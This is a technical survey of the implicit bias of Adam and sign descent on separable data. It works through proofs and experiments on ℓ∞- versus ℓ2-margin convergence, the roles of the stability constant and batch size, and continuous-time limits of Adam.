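Dividing each coordinate by the size of its past gradients is not enough to produce an ℓ∞ bias either. AdaGrad, a predecessor of Adam, divides by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that on separable data, with a small enough fixed step size, this sum stays finite in every coordinate, so the large gradients from early training never lose their influence. They concluded that AdaGrad's final direction depends on the starting point and the step size. Adam uses a running average in which old gradients fade, so it may behave like sign descent late in training.

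### A proof for sign descent

Gunasekar and colleagues scale each step by the dual norm of the gradient. In the ℓ∞ case the step is η‖∇L‖₁ sign(∇L), which shrinks with the loss. Adam's steps do not shrink this way, so sign descent with steps of size η is a closer comparison. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) gives a short proof for such steps, which we simplify below to two classes and the exponential loss.

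Let zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ. Then the score of example i is w·zᵢ, and L(w) = Σᵢ exp(−w·zᵢ). Let γ be the largest possible ℓ∞-margin, and let u be a weight vector with ‖u‖∞ = 1 that attains it, so u·zᵢ ≥ γ for every i.

The gradient cannot be small compared with the loss. Because the ℓ1 norm is dual to the ℓ∞ norm,

‖∇L(w)‖₁ ≥ −u·∇L(w) = Σᵢ exp(−w·zᵢ) (u·zᵢ) ≥ γ L(w)

To first order, a sign step of size ηₜ lowers the loss by ηₜ‖∇L(wₜ)‖₁. The error in this approximation is at most Cηₜ²L(wₜ), where C depends only on the size of the inputs and the largest step. Therefore

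L(wₜ₊₁) ≤ L(wₜ) (1 − γηₜ + Cηₜ²) ≤ L(wₜ) exp(−γηₜ + Cηₜ²)

Let S be the sum of the first t step sizes and Q the sum of their squares. Applying the inequality t times bounds the loss by L(w₀) exp(−γS + CQ). The loss is also at least exp(−smallest score), since it includes that example's term. Taking logarithms gives

smallest score ≥ γS − CQ − log L(w₀)

Meanwhile no weight can have moved further than S, so ‖wₜ‖∞ ≤ ‖w₀‖∞ + S. Dividing the two bounds gives

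ℓ∞-margin of wₜ ≥ (γS − CQ − log L(w₀)) / (S + ‖w₀‖∞)

If the step sizes tend to zero but their sum is infinite, Q/S tends to zero and the right-hand side tends to γ. The margin cannot exceed γ, so it converges to γ. With a fixed step size η, Q/S equals η, and the same bound shows that the margin falls short of γ by at most Cη.

The proof depends on the norm in only two places, the duality inequality and the bound on how far the weights can move. Steps of length η along the negative gradient satisfy both in the ℓ2 norm, so the same argument gives the largest ℓ2-margin. For the logistic loss, the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss over the examples replaces L on the right of the first inequality. The ratio of that sum to L approaches 1 as the loss falls, so the conclusion is the same.

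With step sizes proportional to 1/√t, S grows like √t and Q like log t, so the gap to the best margin shrinks like log t/√t. Ordinary gradient descent is much slower because its steps shrink with the gradient, so its weights grow only like log t. Sign descent is fast because its steps don't shrink with the gradient, and the ℓ∞ norm has little to do with it. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work by Nacson and colleagues (2019), in which gradient descent with normalised steps on the same schedule approaches the largest ℓ2-margin at about 1/√t.

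### The theorem for Adam

Zhang and colleagues proved the corresponding result for Adam with the logistic or the exponential loss. They set ε to 0 and leave out the bias correction, whose effect fades as training goes on. Besides separable data and full-batch gradients, the theorem has three conditions:

- The step sizes never increase, tend to zero and have an infinite sum. They must also not drop too sharply within the span of steps over which Adam averages. Step sizes of (t + 2)^(−a) with a between 0 and 1, including 1, qualify.
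- β1 is at most β2, as in the usual settings.
- No coordinate of the gradient is zero at the starting point. If the inputs come from a continuous, non-degenerate distribution, this holds with probability 1.

Adam's ℓ∞-margin then converges to the largest possible value. If only one direction attains that value, the direction of the weights converges to it. Unlike the ℓ2-margin, the ℓ∞-margin can be largest in several directions at once, and the theorem then doesn't determine which classifier Adam reaches.

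The proved rate depends on how fast the steps shrink:

| Step size at step t | Gap to the largest ℓ∞-margin, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| t^(−a), a below 2/3 | t^(−a/2) |
| t^(−2/3) | log t / t^(1/3) |
| t^(−a), a between 2/3 and 1 | 1 / t^(1−a) |
| 1/t | 1 / log t |

If the step size shrinks quickly, the weights take a long time to outgrow the effect of early training, but if it shrinks slowly, Adam's averages differ more from the current gradient. These two sources of error balance at a = 2/3. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the gap then takes about eight times as many steps, whereas gradient descent has to square the number of steps to halve the distance to its own limit. The bounds grow in proportion to the number of weights and cover the worst case, so they are better guides to the trend than to the gap in a particular run. Zhang and colleagues note that the margin often converges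 faster in practice.

The condition that steps shrink makes Adam's update direction approach the sign of the gradient g. On separable data, a step of size η multiplies the loss, and roughly the gradient too, by about exp(−γη). When η is small, the gradient barely changes over the steps that m and v average, so m is close to g, √v is close to |g|, and m/√v is close to the sign of g. With large steps, the gradient can fall so fast that v still consists mostly of older, larger gradients.

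*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows where this matters for a continuous-time version of Adam with ε = 0. For a linear classifier whose weights converge in direction, step sizes that decay like a power of t, but more slowly than 1/t, give the ℓ∞ bias. With constant steps, the proof also requires the gradient's direction to converge to a vector with no zero entries. Adam would then move all the weights equally, so the proof doesn't cover the example above, where the best weights have different sizes. If the steps grow faster than √t, the ℓ∞ bias disappears. The relative sizes of the entries of v settle at values that depend on early training, much as in AdaGrad, and the final direction depends on the starting point.

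### Why Adam needs a longer proof

Sign descent moves every weight by exactly η, while Adam does so only approximately. Zhang and colleagues show that after enough steps, m differs from the gradient g by at most a constant times ηG, and √v differs from |g| by at most a constant times G√η, where G is the average absolute slope of the loss over the examples. The larger error in √v replaces the η² term of the sign-descent proof with η^(3/2), which is why the best proved rate is near t^(−1/3) instead of t^(−1/2).

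These estimates say little about m/√v in a coordinate whose gradient is close to zero, like that of the second weight in the example. Such a coordinate has little effect on the loss, though, because its gradient is small and m/√v cannot become arbitrarily large. The largest possible value of |m|/√v is

√( β2(1 − β1)² / ((1 − β2)(β2 − β1²)) )

which is about 7.3 when β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999. The condition β1 ≤ β2 keeps it finite. If m averaged over a much longer period than v, it could still contain large old gradients after they had faded from v.

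A single Adam step can move a weight several times further than η. If a weight's gradient has been almost zero for a long time and then jumps to a steady value, each step moves the weight by up to about 6.6η, about a dozen steps after the jump. If the proof allowed for a factor of 7.3 at every step, the bound on the weights would be 7.3 times larger and the guaranteed margin would be only γ/7.3.

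To recover the full margin, the proof has to show that such large moves are rare enough for the average to stay close to η. The case β1 = 0 with a fixed step size shows how this works. For a single coordinate, the definition of v gives

gₜ²/vₜ = 1 + (β2/(1 − β2)) (1 − vₜ₋₁/vₜ) ≤ 1 + (β2/(1 − β2)) (log vₜ − log vₜ₋₁)

The left-hand side is the square of the move, measured in units of η. It can exceed 1 only when v is growing. When we sum over many steps, all the logarithms cancel except the first and the last. The last log v is bounded above because the gradients tend to zero, so the average squared move is at most 1 plus a term that vanishes as training continues. The average move is therefore at most about η. The first logarithm is finite only if the initial gradient is not zero, which is why the theorem has its third condition.

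For the general case, Zhang and colleagues adapted a lemma from Xie and Li's 2024 study of AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights at every step. Once the loss is small enough, no weight exceeds the sum of the later step sizes plus a constant times the sum of the earlier ones. The earlier sum stays fixed while the later sum grows without limit, so the margin still converges to γ.

### More than two classes

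Fan and colleagues extended both results to classifiers with any number of classes. The weights form a matrix W with one row per class, and the classifier predicts the class whose row has the largest inner product with the input. The loss is cross-entropy, the standard generalisation of the logistic loss. An example's score is the inner product for its correct class minus the largest inner product for any wrong class. The ℓ∞-margin is the smallest score across the examples divided by the largest absolute entry of W.

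Sign descent and Adam both maximise this margin. The proved bound on the gap to the maximum margin shrinks like log t/√t for sign descent with steps proportional to 1/√t, and like log t/t^(1/3) for Adam with steps proportional to t^(−2/3). Neither rate contains a factor for the number of classes. Fan and colleagues avoided that factor by bounding Adam's averages separately for each class, instead of treating W as one long vector and reusing the binary proof. The sign-descent argument also covers norms defined only for matrices, such as the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

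Adam's slower rate may come from the proof. Fan and colleagues attribute it to bounding the difference between Adam's update and the sign of the gradient one entry at a time, and they leave open whether a better argument would close the gap. Sign descent converged faster in their experiments, but the two methods used different step-size schedules, so the results don't settle whether Adam itself is slower.

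### Experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 50 random Gaussian inputs in 50 dimensions, with random labels, for a million steps. Adam's ℓ∞-margin approached the largest possible value, but its ℓ2-margin did not. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, approached the largest ℓ2-margin but not the largest ℓ∞-margin. They had drawn ten datasets and kept the one on which the directions maximising the two margins differed most, so the experiment supports the theorem but doesn't show how large the difference usually is. Adam's ℓ∞-margin converged fastest with step sizes proportional to t^(−0.3), although the proved rate for that schedule is only t^(−0.15).

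Fan and colleagues compared Adam, sign descent and normalised gradient descent on data with five classes, 25 dimensions and 50 examples per class. Normalised gradient descent moves along the negative gradient by a distance that doesn't depend on the gradient's length. Adam with ε = 0 and sign descent approached the largest ℓ∞-margin, while normalised gradient descent approached the largest ℓ2-margin. Sign descent and normalised gradient descent used the same step-size schedule, so the difference between them must come from the direction of their steps.

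Adam behaved almost the same with ε = 10⁻⁸ as with ε = 0 over the million steps that Zhang and colleagues ran, but in Fan and colleagues' runs, Adam with ε = 10⁻⁸ began to turn towards the ℓ2-margin once the gradients were small enough. Batch size can also change which margin Adam maximises. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) describes datasets on which Adam with one example per step provably converges to the largest ℓ2-margin, even with ε = 0.

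## How the stability constant and the batch size change the outcome

Zhang and colleagues' theorem that Adam maximises the ℓ∞-margin assumes that the stability constant ε is zero and that gradients are full-batch. In practice ε is positive and most training uses small batches, and either difference can lead Adam to a different classifier. A positive ε affects the outcome only late in training, sometimes later than any practical run would last, whereas small batches affect it from the first epoch.

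### A fixed ε leads to the ℓ2-margin

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?*, proved that full-batch Adam with any fixed ε > 0 converges to the direction with the largest ℓ2-margin, as gradient descent does. The result holds for linearly separable data, the logistic or exponential loss, any starting point and a small enough constant learning rate. It also requires β2 > β1⁴, which the usual settings satisfy.

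On separable data the gradients shrink towards zero, and v shrinks with them. Wang and colleagues put ε inside the square root, so the denominator √(v̂ + ε) tends to √ε in every coordinate. Adam then moves each weight by η/√ε times the averaged gradient, which is gradient descent with momentum. Wang and colleagues prove in the same paper that momentum does not change the limit of gradient descent.

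The proof first shows that the gradients vanish. Under momentum, the loss can rise for a few steps, so Wang and colleagues add a multiple of the last step's squared length, weighted by Adam's denominators, to the loss. This combined quantity never increases, which bounds the sum of the squared steps and forces the gradients to zero. They then show that the weights stay within a bounded distance of ŵ log t, the same path Soudry and colleagues found for gradient descent.

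The theorem seems to contradict the experiment of Soudry and colleagues, in which Adam had still not reached the line with the largest ℓ2-margin after two million epochs. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment and attributed this to the large learning rate, at which gradient descent also stopped slightly short of that line. They also objected to the dataset, because the points that don't determine the margin were about ten times larger than those that do. On a better-scaled dataset, both algorithms approached the largest ℓ2-margin quickly.

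### When the update changes

Fan and Szepesvári worked out how long Adam takes to get from one margin to the other. They analyse full-batch Adam with bias correction, β1 ≤ β2, ε outside the square root, and step sizes η₀(t + 1)^(−a) with a above 1/3 and at most 1. As in the ε = 0 case, small steps keep Adam's update close to what the current gradient g alone would give, which is now the soft-sign map:

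σ(g) = g / (|g| + ε)

A weight whose gradient is 100ε moves by 0.99 times the step size, almost a full sign step. At a gradient of ε, it moves by half the step size. At ε/100, it moves by about 0.0099 times the step size. This factor is close to g/ε, where g is the gradient, so the update is nearly proportional to the gradient.

The proof for sign descent carries over until the gradients get close to ε. A soft-sign step replaces the factor ‖g‖₁ in that proof with

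Σₖ gₖ² / (|gₖ| + ε) ≥ ‖g‖₁ − dε

where d is the number of weights. While ‖g‖₁ is much larger than dε, the loss therefore shrinks at nearly the same rate as under sign descent, roughly like exp(−γS), where γ is the largest possible ℓ∞-margin and S is the sum of the step sizes so far. The gradients shrink at the same rate and reach the size of ε when

S ≈ log(1/ε) / γ

Fan and Szepesvári prove that this is correct to leading order as ε shrinks.

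With ε = 10⁻⁸, a = 1/2, η₀ = 0.1 and γ = 1, log(1/ε) is about 18.4 and S after t steps is about 0.2√t. The two are equal at t ≈ 8,500. This is only a rough estimate, because the correction to S can be as large as a constant times √18.4 ≈ 4.3. Placing ε inside the square root, as Wang and colleagues do, makes the update change at gradients of about 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁸, which lowers the estimate to about 2,100 steps.

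At this point the classifier still has nearly the largest ℓ∞-margin. The loss is about ε, so the smallest score is at least about log(1/ε). No weight is much larger than S, which is about log(1/ε)/γ. Dividing the smallest score by the largest weight therefore gives an ℓ∞-margin close to γ. The theorem bounds the shortfall by a constant times log(1/ε)^(−a), for a below 1. At the default ε = 10⁻⁸, with a = 1/2, this bound is 0.23 times an unspecified constant, so the theorem guarantees little and the experiments are better evidence.

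### Why the classifier changes much later

Once the update follows the gradient, Adam behaves like gradient descent with step size η/ε. Let V be the sum of η over the steps since then. Fan and Szepesvári show that the loss falls like ε/(1 + V) and that the distance the weights move grows only like log(1 + V). But the weights already have a size of about log(1/ε), and turning a vector by a noticeable angle requires a movement comparable to its length. So log V must reach a fixed multiple of log(1/ε), and V therefore a power of 1/ε, before the direction of the weights changes noticeably.

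| Step size at step t | Update follows the gradient after | ℓ2-margin reaches a fixed target after |
|---|---|---|
| t^(−a), a between 1/3 and 1 | log(1/ε)^(1/(1−a)) steps, up to a constant | (1/ε)^(c/(1−a)) steps |
| 1/t | about (1/ε)^(1/(η₀γ)) steps | exp((1/ε)^c) steps |

The target ℓ2-margin is higher than that of any classifier with the largest ℓ∞-margin, but below the maximum. The quantity c is positive and stays between two constants as ε shrinks. It can differ between the two rows, and Fan and Szepesvári do not specify its value. With a step size of 0.1/t, γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁸, even the change in the update would take about 10⁸⁰ steps.

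We can estimate the second time directly in a small example. We take the two training examples from the previous section, (2, −1, 0.1) and (−1, 4, 0.1), and divide them by 1.5 so that γ = 1. After about 8,500 steps in the case above, the weights are near 18.4 × (1, 0.6, 1), the direction sign descent favours. Gradient descent favours (1, 0.6, 0.097), so the third weight must become small relative to the first. Gradient steps now raise both scores together, adding about (1.06, 0.64, 0.10) to the weights for each unit increase in the scores.

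The third weight falls to 0.9 times the first after about 20,000 steps in total, and to 0.75 times the first after tens of millions. It reaches half the first weight only after both scores rise by another 21 or so, which takes about 10²⁰ steps. The classifier starts to turn soon after the update changes, but a run of any realistic length ends much closer to the ℓ∞ solution than to the ℓ2 solution.

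This slow turn can raise or lower accuracy on new inputs long after the classifier fits every training example. Fan and Szepesvári connect it to grokking, in which accuracy on new inputs suddenly improves at this late stage, and to the reverse, in which it gets worse.

### How much of the gap remained in experiments

Fan and Szepesvári tested these predictions on eight datasets, each with 64 examples in 128 dimensions. Each dataset had two Gaussian clusters, one per class, centred on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance 8 from it. The standard deviation rose from 1 in the first coordinate to 3 in the last. Fan and Szepesvári ran Adam from zero weights with step size 0.001/√(t + 1) and eight values of ε, from 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻¹¹.

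At ε = 10⁻¹¹, when the update differed from g/ε by only about 6%, about 83% of the gap in ℓ2-margin remained. This gap is the difference between the largest ℓ2-margin and the best ℓ2-margin available to a classifier with the largest ℓ∞-margin. The sum of step sizes at which the update changed grew with log(1/ε)/γ at 1.036 times the predicted rate. The gap closed more slowly. Only the closing of its first quarter was timed, and that time grew like a power of 1/ε, as predicted.

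They also trained a two-layer ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons to tell handwritten threes from sixes, using 100 images and a constant step size of 0.003. The largest margins of a network are hard to compute, so they used the ℓ2-margins that gradient descent and sign descent reached from the same starting points. The medians over eight runs were:

| ε | Steps until the update followed the gradient | Gap left at that point | Gap left after 100,000 steps |
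|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1,106 | 68% | 50% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 2,970 | 77% | 70% |
| 10⁻¹² | 4,808 | 82% | 78% |

In the median run, the network classified every training image correctly within about ten steps, so the whole change happened at 100% training accuracy. The theorems don't cover networks or constant step sizes, but the pattern is the same. At the default ε, Adam took gradient-like steps for 97% of the run and still kept most of its distance from gradient descent.

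### Shrinking ε during training

If ε shrinks during training, the limit can lie between the two margins. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Annealing Selects the Implicit Bias of Smoothed Sign Descent*, study the soft-sign step with the current gradient in place of Adam's averages, and set

ε = ε₀ exp(−κS)

Sign descent shrinks the gradients like exp(−γS). If κ is between 0 and γ, the gradients fall faster than ε until the two are about the same size. The steps then get smaller, and the gradients and ε shrink at the same rate. The ratio of each gradient coordinate to ε settles at a constant, so each weight moves at a constant fraction of full speed.

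Write u for the vector of these fractions, with signs, and q for the negative gradient divided by ε. The soft-sign map gives uₖ = qₖ/(|qₖ| + 1), or equivalently qₖ = uₖ/(1 − |uₖ|). The vector q is also a combination of the signed inputs zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ with non-negative coefficients. These are the conditions for u to minimise

B(u) = Σₖ [ −|uₖ| − log(1 − |uₖ|) ]  subject to u·zᵢ ≥ κ for every i

Wang and colleagues prove that w/S converges to this minimiser. When κ is small, u is small too, and B(u) is close to half its squared length, so the solution is close to the ℓ2 solution. As κ approaches γ, the constraints leave room only for classifiers with the largest ℓ∞-margin. Solving the problem for the two-example dataset always gives a second weight of 0.6 times the first, while the third depends on κ:

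| κ as a share of γ | Third weight relative to the first |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 |
| close to 1 | 1 |

In this example, the limit is the ℓ∞ solution only if ε shrinks almost as fast as the gradients do under sign descent. If ε shrinks at half that rate, the limit is already close to that of gradient descent.

The theorem requires the exponential loss and step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. It does not extend to Adam, and the experiments don't suggest that it should. The soft-sign method ended at an average distance of 0.09 from the predicted direction, compared with 0.84 for Adam. These were finite runs, so they don't rule out Adam approaching that direction under other schedules or much later in training. Wang and colleagues also ran the soft-sign method with ε fixed at values from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹². The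 sum of step sizes needed for the gradients to reach ε grew with log(1/ε)/γ at 98.5% to 99.4% of the predicted rate, which supports the estimate used above.

### Why small batches matter for sign descent and Adam

The gradient on the full training set is the average of the gradients on the individual examples, so over one epoch with small steps, SGD's updates add up to roughly the same move as full-batch gradient descent. SGD therefore keeps its ℓ2 limit at any batch size, with or without momentum, as Wang, Meng and colleagues proved for the logistic loss and a small enough learning rate. This argument fails for sign descent because averaging the signs of the individual gradients does not generally give the sign of their average.

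*The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) gives an example with two inputs. In one version, the input (1, −0.5) has label +1 and (0.5, −1) has label −1. The weights (1, 1) classify both correctly, and full-batch sign descent from zero moves straight in that direction. With one example per step, the first example always moves the weights along (1, −1) and the second along (−1, 1). The weights therefore stay on a line where they cannot classify both examples correctly, whatever the step sizes and the order of the examples.

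Adam with β1 = β2 = 0 and ε = 0 is the same algorithm, so it fails too. Slower averages let Adam combine information from different examples, but not in the way that full-batch Adam does. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun analyse Adam with ε = 0 when it goes through the examples one at a time in a fixed order. As the steps shrink and β2 approaches 1, its move over one epoch becomes proportional to

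−(Σᵢ gᵢ) / √(Σᵢ gᵢ²)

in each coordinate, where gᵢ is the gradient on example i. Full-batch Adam would divide by |Σᵢ gᵢ|, which leaves only the sign. Here the denominator squares each example's gradient before adding them up, so gradients that cancel in the numerator still count in the denominator. A weight moves quickly if the examples agree about its direction and slowly if they disagree. In the example with two inputs, the formula moves both weights up by the same amount, and Adam finds a correct classifier.

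### The margin that Adam maximises with one example per step

On some datasets, the denominator does not affect the direction. Suppose all coordinates within each input have the same absolute value, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4), all with label +1. Then Σᵢ gᵢ² is the same in every coordinate, and each epoch moves the weights as gradient descent would, except that some examples may count more than others. Baek and colleagues prove that Adam converges to the largest ℓ2-margin on such data for any β1 ≤ β2, provided the loss tends to zero and the steps shrink like t^(−a) with 2/3 < a ≤ 1.

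On these four inputs, the ℓ2 solution has weights in the ratio 1 : 0.68 : 0.58 : 0.26, while the first two weights are equal in every ℓ∞ solution. In the experiment, full-batch Adam reached the largest ℓ∞-margin, and Adam with one example per step reached the largest ℓ2-margin.

For general data, the limit depends on the dataset. Baek and colleagues describe it with a weighted version of the ℓ2 problem:

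minimise Σₖ Mₖ wₖ²  subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i,  with Mₖ = √(Σᵢ cᵢ² xᵢₖ²)

Here cᵢ is the share of example i in the gradient late in training, and only the examples with the smallest score have a positive share. The norm in this problem is a Mahalanobis norm, an ℓ2 norm that weights the coordinates differently. The weights Mₖ depend on the shares cᵢ, which must in turn be proportional to the KKT multipliers λᵢ of the constraints at the solution. So the limit is a fixed point, where the shares that define the problem match the shares its solution produces.

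Baek and colleagues prove that at least one fixed point exists and that one of them gives the limit, but they do not prove that there is only one. The proof covers the simplified update in the formula above, and assumes that the weights and the updates converge in direction and that the examples with the smallest score are linearly independent. To find a fixed point, they start from equal shares, solve the problem, update the shares and repeat. They do not prove that this procedure converges, but it did so within 20 rounds in all their experiments.

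For the two-example dataset from the previous section, the fixed point is (1, 0.6, 1.83). Both examples have a small positive third feature, so both push the third weight up, but they push the first weight in opposite directions. Adam with one example per step therefore makes the third weight 1.83 times as large as the first. That ratio is 1 for full-batch Adam and 0.097 for gradient descent, so small batches move Adam further from gradient descent on this dataset.

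Baek and colleagues trained Adam with one example per step on ten Gaussian inputs in 50 dimensions. It reached the predicted fixed point, which was closer to the ℓ2 solution than full-batch Adam's limit was. On the inputs (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 2, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.1, 4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 8), it reached the ℓ∞ solution instead. There the first example ends up with the smallest score and dominates the gradient, so Σᵢ gᵢ and √(Σᵢ gᵢ²) have the same size in each coordinate and Adam's update keeps only the gradient's sign.

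Raising the batch size on the Gaussian data from 1 to 2, 5 and then all 10 examples moved the result steadily towards the ℓ∞ solution. Changing β1 made no difference when β2 was 0.95. Lowering β2 to 0.5 or 0.1 moved the result away from the predicted fixed point, and Baek and colleagues have no theory for that case.

### Averaging the gradient before taking its sign

Sign descent with momentum, also called Signum, averages the batch gradients first and then takes the sign of the average. If β is close enough to 1, the average covers many batches and is close to the full gradient, so the sign is usually right. Baek and colleagues prove that Signum then comes within any chosen distance s of the largest ℓ∞-margin γ, at any batch size. With k batches per epoch, s at most γ/2 and D the largest ℓ1 norm of any input, it is enough that

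1 − β < s / (2D k(k − 1))

With ten batches and s equal to a hundredth of D, this requires β above 0.9999. In the Gaussian experiment, a β of 0.99 was enough even with one example per step, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

Baek and colleagues' proof uses the same batches in the same order in every epoch. Li and colleagues allow a fresh random shuffle each time and cover steepest descent in a family of norms, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They show that momentum brings the margin within 2(1 − β)k(k² − 1)R of its maximum, where k is the number of batches and R bounds the ℓ1 norm of the inputs, provided this bound is smaller than the maximum margin. For ten batches, the bound is about eleven times Baek and colleagues' bound for the same β. More momentum improves the final margin but slows the proved convergence by factors that grow with k/(1 − β).

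Small batches can also change the outcome under the ℓ2 norm, so the problem is not specific to the ℓ∞ norm. Li and colleagues used normalised gradient descent to train linear classifiers on 200 examples from ten classes. With the full batch, it approached the largest ℓ2-margin, but with batches of 20 and no momentum, it did not. Momentum of 0.5 helped somewhat, and 0.99 restored the full-batch result. Dividing a gradient by its length is non-linear too, so the normalised steps from different batches don't add up to the full-batch step.

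A method called variance reduction removes the shortfall completely. At the start of each epoch, it stores the weights and the full gradient at those weights. Each step then uses

batch gradient now − batch gradient at the stored weights + full gradient at the stored weights

As the steps shrink, the current weights stay close to the stored ones, so the first two terms nearly cancel and leave the full gradient. Li and colleagues prove that steepest descent with this correction reaches the same maximum margin as with full batches, at any batch size and with or without momentum. The proved rate is even slower, and the method needs an extra pass over the data each epoch.

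Without either correction, the number of examples in a class can matter more than how hard they are to classify. Li and colleagues show this for data in which each class has its own coordinate, and each input has a positive value in its class's coordinate and zeros elsewhere. With one example per step, sign descent gives each coordinate weights proportional to the number of examples in its class, regardless of how large the inputs are. Full-batch sign descent instead maximises the margin, which depends on the examples with the smallest scores, not on the number of examples.

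All these small-batch results assume ε = 0 or use methods without ε. For small batches with a positive ε, Wang, Meng and colleagues prove that RMSProp, which is Adam with β1 = 0, reaches the largest ℓ2-margin if its steps shrink like 1/√t and β2 is close enough to 1. They could not extend the proof to Adam with momentum, the version most people use. Fan and Szepesvári leave open when the change happens with small batches.

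## Continuous-time descriptions of Adam and the effect of finite steps

Gradient descent has one continuous-time limit, gradient flow, but Adam has several, depending on whether and how β1 and β2 change as the step size η goes to zero.

| As η shrinks | Time that k steps take | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| β1 and β2 stay fixed, full batch | kη | sign descent in continuous time, smoothed by ε |
| 1 − β1 and 1 − β2 shrink in proportion to η | kη | differential equations for the weights and both averages |
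| β1 and β2 tend to 1 while the gradient noise grows like 1/η | kη² | a stochastic differential equation |

### Fixed averages lead to sign descent

Suppose β1 and β2 stay at 0.9 and 0.999. The average v then covers about a thousand steps whatever the step size. In continuous time each step lasts η, so the memory of v lasts about η/(1 − β2), which shrinks to zero with η. Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *A Qualitative Study of the Dynamic Behavior for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, proved that full-batch Adam then approaches the solution of

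dw/dt = −∇L(w) / (|∇L(w)| + ε)

in each coordinate, over any finite stretch of time. They assume that the gradient is bounded and does not change too abruptly. The right-hand side is the soft-sign map from the previous section, and as ε goes to zero it becomes sign-descent flow, dw/dt = −sign(∇L(w)).

On separable data with the exponential loss, the earlier proof for sign descent also applies to sign-descent flow, with no step-size error. The flow therefore maximises the ℓ∞-margin, just as gradient flow maximises the ℓ2-margin.

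This flow is less convenient to work with, though, because the sign jumps when a gradient coordinate crosses zero. When that happens, the weight is defined to move at whatever speed between −1 and 1 keeps the coordinate at zero. In the earlier two-example dataset, the second weight settles at a speed of 0.6 under this rule. A positive ε removes the jump, and the same weight reaches a speed of 0.6 when its gradient has size 1.5ε.

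The theorem of Ma and colleagues also does not cover the end of training. Their bound on the gap between Adam and the flow grows exponentially with t/ε, so at ε = 10⁻⁸ it is useless for any realistic step size. Statements about where Adam ends up need separate proofs, such as those of the margin theorems for finite steps.

### Longer averages keep the memory

At a typical step size of 0.001 and β2 = 0.999, the memory of v lasts about one unit of time. Sign descent can move every weight by 1 in that time, which is a large change for most network weights. A limit that discards the memory may therefore leave out much of Adam's behavior.

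Barakat and Bianchi (2018), in *Convergence and Dynamical Behavior of the ADAM Algorithm for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, keep it by letting β1 and β2 approach 1 as η shrinks, so that (1 − β1)/η tends to a constant c₁ and (1 − β2)/η to a constant c₂. Their limit is a system of three equations:

dw/dt = −m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

dm/dt = c₁ (∇L(w) − m)

dv/dt = c₂ (S(w) − v)

Here S(w) is the average of the squared batch gradients, and the bias correction becomes m̂ = m/(1 − exp(−c₁t)) and v̂ = v/(1 − exp(−c₂t)). S(w) equals the squared gradient with full batches, but with small batches it also includes the variance of the batch gradients, even though the limit is not random.

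Unlike in gradient flow, the loss can rise along this flow because m may still point in an old direction. Barakat and Bianchi show that the loss plus a weighted sum of the squares of m always falls, provided c₂ ≤ 4c₁. Because of the bias correction, this total starts at the initial loss, so the loss never returns to its starting value. They also prove that the flow approaches points where the gradient is zero. This result assumes that the loss grows without bound in every direction, which rules out the logistic loss on separable data. It also assumes that, at every point, each weight has a nonzero gradient on some batch, which rules out an exact fit under the squared loss.

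The default settings with η = 0.001 correspond to c₁ = 100 and c₂ = 1. Ma and colleagues found that Adam behaves like sign descent when both constants are large. Lowering the learning rate during training without changing β1 and β2 raises both constants and so pushes Adam towards sign descent. The margin theorem of Zhang and colleagues uses such a schedule.

*The Implicit Bias for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2020) uses flows for RMSProp and for Adam without momentum to find the directions that a network's weights approach.

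### Gradient noise in the denominator

Neither of these limits is random, because small steps average out the noise from the choice of batch. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, derived limits in which the noise survives. They explain the scaling with a loss whose true gradient is a constant vector g, while each batch gradient has added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. When β2 is close to 1, v settles near g² + σ². If the noise is much larger than g, RMSProp's step is approximately

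−(η/σ) × batch gradient

After k steps, the weights have moved by −(kη/σ)g on average, with a random spread of about √k η. To keep both quantities the same as η shrinks, k has to grow like 1/η² and σ like 1/η. So k steps correspond to a time of kη², whereas for SGD they correspond to kη. The same scaling implies that when a batch four times larger halves σ, the learning rate should double, and a quarter as many steps then give the same average movement and spread.

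Under heavy noise, the average step is proportional to the gradient, so the limit is no longer a form of sign descent. If the noise differs between coordinates, each coordinate's learning rate is η divided by its own σ. The same effect appeared in the previous section, where Adam with one example per step divides the summed gradient by the square root of the summed squared gradients.

Memoryless sign descent changes in a similar way. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the average move of a weight is −η erf(g/(σ√2)), where g is now that weight's true gradient and erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. A gradient of 3σ gives an average move of size 0.997η, one of σ gives 0.68η, and one of 0.1σ gives 0.08η. The average move is close to −η sign(g) when the gradient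 is large relative to σ, and roughly proportional to g/σ when it is small.

Noise smooths the sign much as ε does, but ε stays fixed during training. On separable data, however, sampling noise shrinks along with the gradients because both are proportional to the slopes of the loss. The ratio g/σ therefore need not tend to zero, and noise alone need not make Adam converge to the maximum ℓ2-margin solution.

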